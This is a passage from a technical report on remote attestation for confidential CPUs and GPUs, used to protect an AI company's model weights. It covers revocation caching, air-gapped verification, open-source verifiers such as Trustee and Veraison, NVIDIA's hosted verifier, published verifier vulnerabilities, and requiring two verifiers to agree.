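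The reference values for a given driver should rarely change, so they are easy to cache. Revocation responses are harder to cache because they may be valid for only a day, and NVIDIA's default policy requires each one to contain a fresh nonce from the verifier, which a cached response can't provide. A verifier that uses cached responses presumably has to drop the nonce requirement and rely on their validity dates.

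### How a cache can hide a revocation

If a verifier accepts stored revocation data for T hours, it can keep accepting a revoked key for up to T hours. The worst case occurs when the manufacturer revokes the key just after the verifier downloads the data. If the verifier waits until the data expires before replacing it, the average delay is T/2.

Delays can also add up. A central cache might keep data for 24 hours, and a verifier might keep its own copy for another 24. A token that lasts eight hours would extend the total to 56 hours, unless the manufacturer's expiry date came first. A server that already has the weights key keeps it until somebody shuts the server down, regardless of these delays.

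The TEE.fail attack extracted keys from Intel and AMD servers, and the researchers built a bot that forged quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its revocation lists and told everyone running a verifier to make sure their list was newer than 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 2025. Intel also warned that forged quotes would still pass the sample verification tool the researchers had distributed with the bot, because the tool contained an older list.

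A production verifier could have had the same problem. If it had downloaded the list at 1 p.m. that day, Intel's 30-day limit would have let it use that copy until December 9. It could have accepted the bot's quotes for a month while following Intel's expiry rules.

A company can avoid most of this delay by replacing the data long before it expires. If it downloads a new copy every R hours but accepts an existing copy for up to T hours, an ordinary revocation takes effect within R hours, and the verifier can still keep working through an outage of at least T − R hours.

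| New copy every | Accept a copy for | Normal maximum delay | Maximum delay if someone blocks updates | Outage it can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 24 hours | 30 days | 24 hours | 30 days | 29 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | None |

The settings in the top row would cover a single outage of 7.2 hours, which is all the downtime that NVIDIA's target allows. The middle row suits Intel's data if the company worries more about outages than about an attacker who can block its updates.

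#### Who controls the cache

Whoever runs a cache, such as Microsoft's cache of Intel data, can withhold updates without forging anything, and so controls how old the data is. An operator who had extracted a key from a rented Intel server could withhold the list that revoked it, and the AI company's verifier would not detect this for up to 30 days. The company can safely use the operator's cache for certificates, but it should download revocation lists itself.

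Automata, which sells blockchain-based attestation, argues in *Intel SGX/TDX DCAP* that private caches lead to inconsistent updates and require trust in whoever runs them. Its alternative stores Intel's data on a public blockchain, where everybody can see the same copy. That would expose a cache operator who gave one customer older data than the rest, but somebody still has to upload each new list promptly.

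NVIDIA deals with the problem by contract. A company that stores the output of NVIDIA's services while providing a product to its own customers has several duties under NVIDIA's 2026 terms:

- It must not alter the output if it presents it as coming from NVIDIA.
- It must tell customers accurately where the output came from and what it contains.
- It must promptly inform customers about revocations and explain how to fix any resulting security problem.
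- It must publish how often it stores new data, state that NVIDIA may update its data more often, and link to NVIDIA's documentation.

The AI company can therefore look up how often its GPU cloud updates the data and decide whether that is good enough. But the terms don't set a maximum age for the data or define "promptly", and the provider owes these duties to NVIDIA, so the AI company should write its own limit into its contract with the provider.

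### Verification without an internet connection

Some customers want to run a model on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. All the collateral then has to arrive by hand. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes the procedure for that company's key-release software:

1. On the isolated server, an administrator generates a file that identifies the AMD certificates it needs.

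2. On a connected computer, the administrator uses this file to download the certificates from the KDS, then copies them to the isolated server.

3. The administrator also downloads AMD's revocation list for the processor line and loads it into the key-release software, which runs on a different machine.

4. The software checks that AMD signed the list, that it hasn't expired and that it isn't older than the one already stored.

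5. When a confidential workload starts, it sends the stored certificates with its evidence. The software checks them against the list without contacting AMD.

The certificates come with the evidence, but the verifier keeps the revocation list, so a dishonest host can't replace the list. Verification fails if the software has no current list. By default a list lasts 24 hours, so someone would have to bring in a new one every day. Administrators can extend this limit or rely on AMD's own expiry date.

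A longer limit is riskier with Intel and NVIDIA, which can revoke individual devices, than with AMD, which can't. Operators can also register an Intel server offline, with an Intel tool that saves the server's details in a file for another computer to submit. After that, they have to bring in new collateral at least every 30 days.

GPUs are more difficult to attest offline. NVIDIA's local verifier runs on the server itself but normally still contacts the reference-value and revocation services, although NVIDIA describes local attestation as ideal for air-gapped systems. One developer who tried it on an isolated H200 server found that attestation failed when the revocation request timed out. Trust Outpost is meant to solve this problem, although someone would presumably have to keep supplying it with new data.

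An isolated verifier also has to rely on its own clock, because it can't check the time against an internet time service. Anyone who could set the clock back by a month could make an expired revocation list look current.

An air-gapped server can't reach a key service on the AI company's premises either, so the company has to install one at the customer's site. The customer's administrators might then be able to change the clock or hold back new revocation lists. Anjuna's software also has an emergency override that suspends revocation checking, so the AI company would need to keep control of that setting.

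## Running the verifier yourself

A company that runs its own key service and keeps its own revocation data already does part of a verifier's work. It can do the rest by putting a verification library inside the key service or running a separate verification service. It can also pay for verification by an outside party that neither makes the chips nor rents out the machines.

With a library, the key service checks the raw evidence by calling a function in its own process, so there is no token to forge or steal. But the library has to parse evidence that an attacker may have written, in the same process that holds the weights key. A bug that let an attacker run code through malformed evidence could expose the key directly.

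Running the verifier as a separate service keeps its parser away from the key and lets several key services share one verifier. The verifier must then send its result to those services, so the company has to protect a token-signing key and check the token's signature.

An outside party, such as an auditor or an industry body, could run the same open-source software for many customers and spread the cost of specialists across them. It would have no machines or chips of its own to defend. But for the AI company it would be another hosted verifier, with its own administrators and signing key, and it would still rely on certificates from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA.

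### The open-source options

Trustee, from the Confidential Containers project, comes closest to fully replacing a hosted verifier. Its Attestation Service appraises evidence, its Reference Value Provider Service (RVPS) stores the expected measurements, and its Key Broker Service (KBS) receives requests and releases secrets. According to *TrustMee*, Trustee has 11 built-in verifiers. It needs separate verifiers for an Azure VM and a bare-metal server with the same processor, because Azure wraps the hardware report in vTPM evidence. Trustee itself runs on an ordinary server without a TEE or GPU.

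Red Hat sells a supported build. It supported version 1.0 for production use on its OpenShift platform on Azure, but offered only a preview for bare-metal servers. Version 1.1 added a preview of GPU attestation, according to Red Hat.

Veraison is a set of components for building a verification service. It joined the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's main confidential computing body, in May 2022 (*The CCC Welcomes the Veraison Project*, 2022). Veraison has no key broker, so the AI company would have to connect it to a key service of its own. Oracle (2025) contributed a plugin for AMD SEV-SNP and a tool for building reference values.

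The other projects are libraries and command-line tools, and most cover a single manufacturer.

| Project | Maintainer | What it covers | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Confidential Containers | AMD, Intel and other CPUs, Azure's variants, NVIDIA GPUs | Below version 1.0 upstream in late 2025; Red Hat supports its own build |
| Veraison | An open community | AMD SEV-SNP, Arm and others, through plugins | Developers still active in March 2026 |
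| go-sev-guest, go-tdx-guest | Google | AMD reports and Intel quotes | Libraries only, so the calling program supplies the policy |
| snpguest, sev-snp-measure | VirTEE, a community project | AMD reports and expected launch measurements | Command-line tools |
| DCAP Quote Verification Library | Intel | SGX and TDX quotes | Intel's own implementation, which Trustee uses |
| dcap-qvl | Phala | SGX and TDX quotes | Needs version 0.3.9 or later because of a serious flaw |
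| NVIDIA Attestation SDK | NVIDIA | GPUs and NVSwitches | Version 1.0.0 in January 2026, 1.2.0 in March |

Unlike the other tools, VirTEE's sev-snp-measure calculates the launch measurement that a VM should have, for a verifier to compare with the evidence. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, cites the tool for this purpose.

NVIDIA's kit is the newest. It is written in C++, with an interface for the Rust language, and its release archive lists four numbered versions from its first three months. It replaced an older kit written in Python. NVIDIA stopped adding features to the Python version on March 15, 2026 and ended all support on September 15, so companies still using it no longer get security patches.

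### An appraisal with Trustee

Suppose the AI company runs Red Hat's build of Trustee in its own data center and rents a server with an Intel CPU and one H100 GPU. The inference software is in a container, which runs in a confidential VM of its own. Red Hat (2026) describes the exchange, which in this case goes as follows:

1. The company prepares the CPU's reference values. Red Hat's tool, veritas, calculates them from the OpenShift version, the VM's settings and the kernel's command line. The company loads them into the RVPS, which is empty by default. The calculation happens locally, but Red Hat built the system image that it describes.

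2. When the VM needs the weights key, its software contacts the KBS. The KBS returns a challenge, which serves as the nonce, and a session cookie. This step is entirely local.

3. The VM collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends both to the KBS, which passes them to the Attestation Service.

4. The Attestation Service appraises the CPU evidence with its built-in verifier. The company's machine does the checking, but Intel supplies the root key, the certificates, the revocation lists and the TCB data, either directly or through a cache. On an AMD server, AMD would supply the root key and the chip's certificate, and the company would have to set the minimum firmware versions itself.

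5. The Attestation Service sends the GPU evidence to NRAS, NVIDIA's hosted verifier, which does the whole appraisal, including revocation and reference values, and returns its claims. None of this happens locally.

6. A policy engine compares the CPU claims with the values in the RVPS. It also applies a GPU policy to NVIDIA's claims, but the default policy requires no GPU reference values because NRAS has already made the comparison.

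7. The Attestation Service issues a token with separate results for the CPU and the GPU.

8. The VM asks for the weights key. The KBS applies a second policy, which determines what a machine with these results may have, and releases the key.

The company operates the verifier, but NVIDIA decides whether the GPU passes, because one line in the configuration sets the NVIDIA verifier's type to "Remote". This also happens outside Red Hat. According to NVIDIA, the standard installation of the original Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default. A team could install Trustee to avoid hosted verifiers and still be using one without noticing.

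Red Hat had a commercial reason to build it this way. Its internal planning ticket, *Implement NVIDIA NRAS based Trustee for CoCo with GPU on Bare Metal*, notes that customers and NVIDIA, as a partner, might want NRAS as "the primary choice of attestation".

Trustee also has a local mode, which compares the GPU's measurements with hashes the company has entered in the RVPS. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* rules this mode out for the current product, OpenShift sandboxed containers 1.12, and advises against using any GPU attestation in production while it remains a preview. A company that wanted local mode would need the original Trustee. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a middle option, NVIDIA's own local verifier, which makes the comparison locally but downloads the manifests and revocation data.

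| | Trustee, remote mode | Trustee, local mode | NVIDIA's local verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the GPU's measurements | NVIDIA | The company | The company |
| Where the reference values come from | NVIDIA | Hashes that the company enters | NVIDIA's signed manifests |
| Revocation | NVIDIA checks it | No live check, since the mode works offline | The verifier asks NVIDIA's OCSP service |
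| Could a forged NRAS result release the key? | Yes | No | No |

In local mode, the company still has to get the hashes, either by copying them from NVIDIA's manifests or by recording them from a GPU that it believes to be good. It has to repeat this for each new driver. NVIDIA's local verifier is probably the better choice for a company with an internet connection.

The arrangement also adds Red Hat as a supplier. It provides the verifier, the image inside the VM and the tool that calculates what the verifier should expect, so it could endorse a harmful image just as Google could endorse harmful firmware. But Red Hat's image includes NVIDIA's kernel driver, which the GPU's own measurements leave out. When the CPU evidence matches the reference values for that image, the company knows which driver is handling its weights.

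### NVIDIA's "most secure" option

NVIDIA, by contrast, rates its hosted service as more secure than local attestation. Its page on the service is titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. A comparison in NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists the security level of remote attestation as "Highest", and that of both local attestation and Trust Outpost, the version for customers' own premises, as "High".

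NVIDIA gives few reasons to use its remote service, and they mostly concern convenience: infrastructure that NVIDIA manages, automatic updates and audit trails. Its comparison is also inconsistent about the local option, which it says has "zero network dependencies after setup" but rates as having medium network dependency.

The ranking does make sense if the local verifier runs inside the VM that is asking for the key. NVIDIA's sample code for both options comes from a folder called `guest_tools`, which suggests that its engineers had this setup in mind. A modified VM could skip the local check and report success to the key service, but it couldn't forge NVIDIA's signature on a token from the hosted service, NRAS. The old Python kit seems to have made this problem worse, because NVIDIA lists secure signing of the local verifier's tokens among the improvements in its replacement.

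But a local verifier can run outside the VM. The new kit's command-line tool has separate commands for collecting evidence and appraising it, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++*. Its library can appraise evidence "in the current process", according to NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification*. That process can be the AI company's key service. The VM then only collects the evidence and has no more power over the result than it would with NRAS.

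For a company in that position, the local verifier is arguably safer than NRAS. The company has to trust NVIDIA's root key, manifests and revocation data in either case. With NRAS, it also has to trust the servers that do the comparison and the key that signs the answer. NVIDIA says the servers run in an enclave but offers no way to check it. By running the verifier locally, the company gives up NVIDIA's prompt maintenance of it.

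A verifier inside the VM can also be sound, provided the key service first checks the CPU evidence and recognizes the verifier software. CENSUS relied on this order in its tests on Google Cloud. Without the CPU check, a compromised VM could falsely report that it passed.

### What "affirming" means

Trustee and Veraison both report results in a standard format, the EAT Attestation Result. The verifier rates a machine in eight categories, such as hardware, configuration and executables. A rating from 2 to 31 is "affirming", and a zero means that the verifier makes no claim. An overall status summarizes the ratings.

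Red Hat and Oracle have each published a sample result with the overall status "affirming". The table shows the groups in which at least one sample has a rating. The other four groups are zero in both samples.

| Group | Trustee, Intel CPU | Trustee, NVIDIA GPU | Veraison, AMD CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Configuration | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Executables | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Protection of memory from outsiders | 0 | 0 | 2 |

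The Veraison sample affirms that the processor is genuine and protects its memory, but it does not cover the software. A key service that read only the overall status would release the weights key to an AMD machine running any software. The gap may be in this early demonstration rather than in Veraison, since the company could write a policy that covers the launch measurement. Still, two verifiers can report the same overall status after checking different things.

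Red Hat is also slightly wrong to say that Trustee's default policy for releasing secrets requires every group to be in the affirming range. Five of the eight groups in each of Red Hat's own results are zero, so the policy presumably ignores zeros. A company should test this and explicitly require a rating for executables.

### The work of keeping it right

In *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), the company kvant describes running Trustee for the AI products on its own cluster. It found that most deployments put more effort into managing reference values than into writing policies, and calls managing those values "a discipline of its own" when CPU, GPU, firmware and kernel versions all keep changing.

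In Red Hat's example, the command for veritas includes the OpenShift version, the maximum number of CPUs, the permitted processor features and more than 20 kernel settings. Changing one of these can change the expected measurements, and the container then fails attestation until somebody runs the tool again. One of the kernel settings turns on an interface for inspecting tokens, which Red Hat warns can make the workload vulnerable and isn't meant for production. If a developer generated reference values from the example and left them in place, Trustee would keep accepting the weaker configuration.

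The operator also has to maintain the verifier. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* lists administrator credentials, a web certificate, a certificate for checking tokens, and separate policies for the CPU, the GPU and the release of secrets. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* makes the operator responsible for backup copies of Trustee and the connection to an external key store. A server with many GPUs can produce a token too big for an HTTP request header, but a Trustee setting can shorten it.

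NVIDIA refers readers to the Confidential Containers project for help in production. A company without a support contract would need at least two or three people who understand attestation well enough to fix a failure at night without switching off the check.

#### Where the verifier runs

Kvant writes that a verifier "inherits the security of wherever it runs". An administrator who can change Trustee's policy or read its memory doesn't need to attack a TEE. If the AI company put Trustee on the rented server's cluster, the server's operator would control both the machine and the verifier that checks it. Red Hat therefore tells customers to run Trustee on a separate cluster in a place they trust.

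The company kvant put its copy of Trustee on IBM's LinuxONE mainframes, in a TEE meant to keep out even the mainframes' operator. This protects Trustee from kvant's ordinary administrators, but it adds IBM to the hardware makers that must be trusted, and somebody still has to check the evidence from the mainframe.

This verifier is self-hosted for kvant, but kvant's customers use it as a hosted service from the company that also runs the machines. To be independent of kvant, they would have to attest the mainframe themselves or run their own Trustee.

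### Flaws in open-source verifiers

Three published vulnerabilities show how a verifier can fail even when its cryptography is sound.

Trustee's tokens contain a public key for checking their signature. OSV's *CVE-2024-51997* (2024) explains that before version 0.8.2, the KBS accepted any key in the token. Someone who intercepted a token could change the results, insert their own public key and sign the new version, and the KBS would accept it. Intel's advice to ignore the key address in a token's header guards against a similar attack.

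Before version 0.15.0, Trustee also let any client that could reach it replace its attestation policy, because it didn't check whether the request came from an administrator. OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025) rates this as high severity. In the weights example, the rented server must be able to reach Trustee, so its operator probably could too. The operator could have installed a policy that approved any software, then started a genuine confidential VM with a program that copied the weights key.

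The third flaw was in dcap-qvl, Phala's library for Intel quotes. The library downloaded the identity of Intel's quoting enclave and Intel's signature on it, but NVD's *CVE-2026-22696 Detail* states that it skipped part of the verification. An attacker could therefore supply a false identity that approved their own enclave, which could then sign quotes for machines that didn't exist. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-326* states that every deployment using the library for SGX or TDX was affected and that the only remedy was updating to version 0.3.9.

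A verifier that gets Intel's data from somebody else's cache is therefore protected against forged data only if it checks Intel's signatures properly.

*TrustMee* addresses a different kind of bug, memory errors. Trustee's verifiers rely on large libraries in C and C++, which allow such errors. One of these libraries, OpenSSL, has had flaws in its certificate parsing that let attackers run code. Because the verifiers share one process, a bug in the verifier for one obscure platform could give an attacker control over the results for every platform. Veraison reduces the danger by running each plugin as a separate process. *TrustMee* goes further and confines each verifier in a WebAssembly sandbox, which adds less than 3 milliseconds for AMD evidence when the host speeds up the cryptography.

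All three published flaws, however, were missing checks rather than memory errors, and a sandbox would have run the faulty code as written. Phala's library is in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and *TrustMee* uses it for its own Intel components. A company choosing a verifier should look for tests that include evidence the verifier should reject, as well as for a safe language.

Hosted verifiers don't necessarily have fewer bugs. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service, but the CENSUS report gives no details, so customers can't tell whether they relied on a false result. When a bug is found in Trustee, its users can look up the affected versions and check their logs. However, Intel can fix its service for all customers at once, while an old copy of Trustee stays vulnerable until its owner updates it.

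### AI services whose clients do the checking

So far the relying party has been a company protecting its weights. Users of an AI service can also be relying parties, because they want to know where their prompts are going. Some private inference services let the user's own software verify the evidence.

Tinfoil, which began offering open models on confidential GPU servers in 2025, has its client software verify the server on the user's computer, without a token from a hosted verifier. The client downloads the server's evidence and checks the processor's signature. It compares the measurement in the evidence with the one for Tinfoil's published source code, which Tinfoil's build process records in Sigstore, a public log of software signatures. The evidence also identifies the server's encryption key, and the client sends prompts only over a connection that uses this key.

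The user still depends on the processor maker's root key and on somebody having read the source code. The client can check the GPU indirectly if the measured software on the server does not start until the GPU passes attestation. The GPU result is then reliable only if that software and NVIDIA's reference values are correct.

It also matters who supplies the program that checks the attestation. A website that sends visitors this program each time they open the page can send one of them a version that always reports success. An installed program with public source code is harder to tamper with unnoticed.

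Client-side checking also means more verifiers to patch. Phala offered dcap-qvl in packages for web pages and for JavaScript servers, and after the flaw it told users of those packages to switch to a different one. An AI company can update one key service in an afternoon, but the same fix takes much longer to reach every application that has copied the library.

### Requiring two verifiers to agree

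A company that doesn't want to rely on a single verifier can send the same evidence to two and release the key only if both approve. Suppose its key service requires a pass from both its own Trustee and Intel Trust Authority for the same TDX quote. An attacker who exploited the flaw in Trustee's policy protection would get a pass from Trustee, but Intel would still apply the company's original policy and reject the VM.

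The benefit of a second verifier depends on how much it shares with the first. Let s be the chance that a fault in something they share, such as Intel's data, lets a given piece of bad evidence through, and let u be the chance that a fault in one verifier's own code or administration does. If these chances are small and the separate faults are independent, the probability that a single verifier fails is about s + u, and the probability that both fail together is about s + u². If, for illustration, s is 0.1% and u is 1%, the second verifier reduces the risk from 1.1% to 0.11%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from what the verifiers share, so a third would hardly help.

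| Fault | Would a second verifier catch it? |
|---|---|
| A missing check in one verifier | Yes, unless both use the same library |
| A stolen signing key or an altered policy at one verifier | Yes |
| A wrong reference value | Only if the verifiers get their values from different places |
| A revocation that the manufacturer delays | No |
| A signing key that an attacker has extracted from a chip | No |

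The last row includes Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors because it lets an attacker forge evidence that every correct verifier would accept.

Two verifiers that run the same code will make the same mistakes, and shared code is easy to overlook. Trustee and Veraison each maintain their own verifier for AMD SEV-SNP. *TrustMee* criticizes this as duplicated effort, but it is valuable to a company that wants to compare results from two verifiers, because two teams are less likely to leave out the same check. *TrustMee*'s own design would remove this benefit, because the evidence would arrive with its verification code and both verifiers would run it. For Intel quotes, Trustee uses Intel's library, so a company that pairs it with another verifier should find out whether that one does too.

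Kostal et al. (2026), in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, propose a standard result for a confidential VM with a GPU. They expect relying parties to release secrets only when every component has passed and the verifier has confirmed that the components belong together. A single verifier can produce the whole result, so requiring both the CPU and the GPU to pass doesn't protect against a faulty verifier.

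A second opinion is hardest to get for GPUs. If the company requires passes from Trustee and Intel Trust Authority, both will normally send the GPU evidence to NRAS, so both approvals will depend on NVIDIA's verdict. Replacing one of the two with NVIDIA's local verifier would catch a forged NRAS token or a fault in NVIDIA's servers, but not a bad manifest, because NRAS and the local verifier would compare the GPU with the same file.
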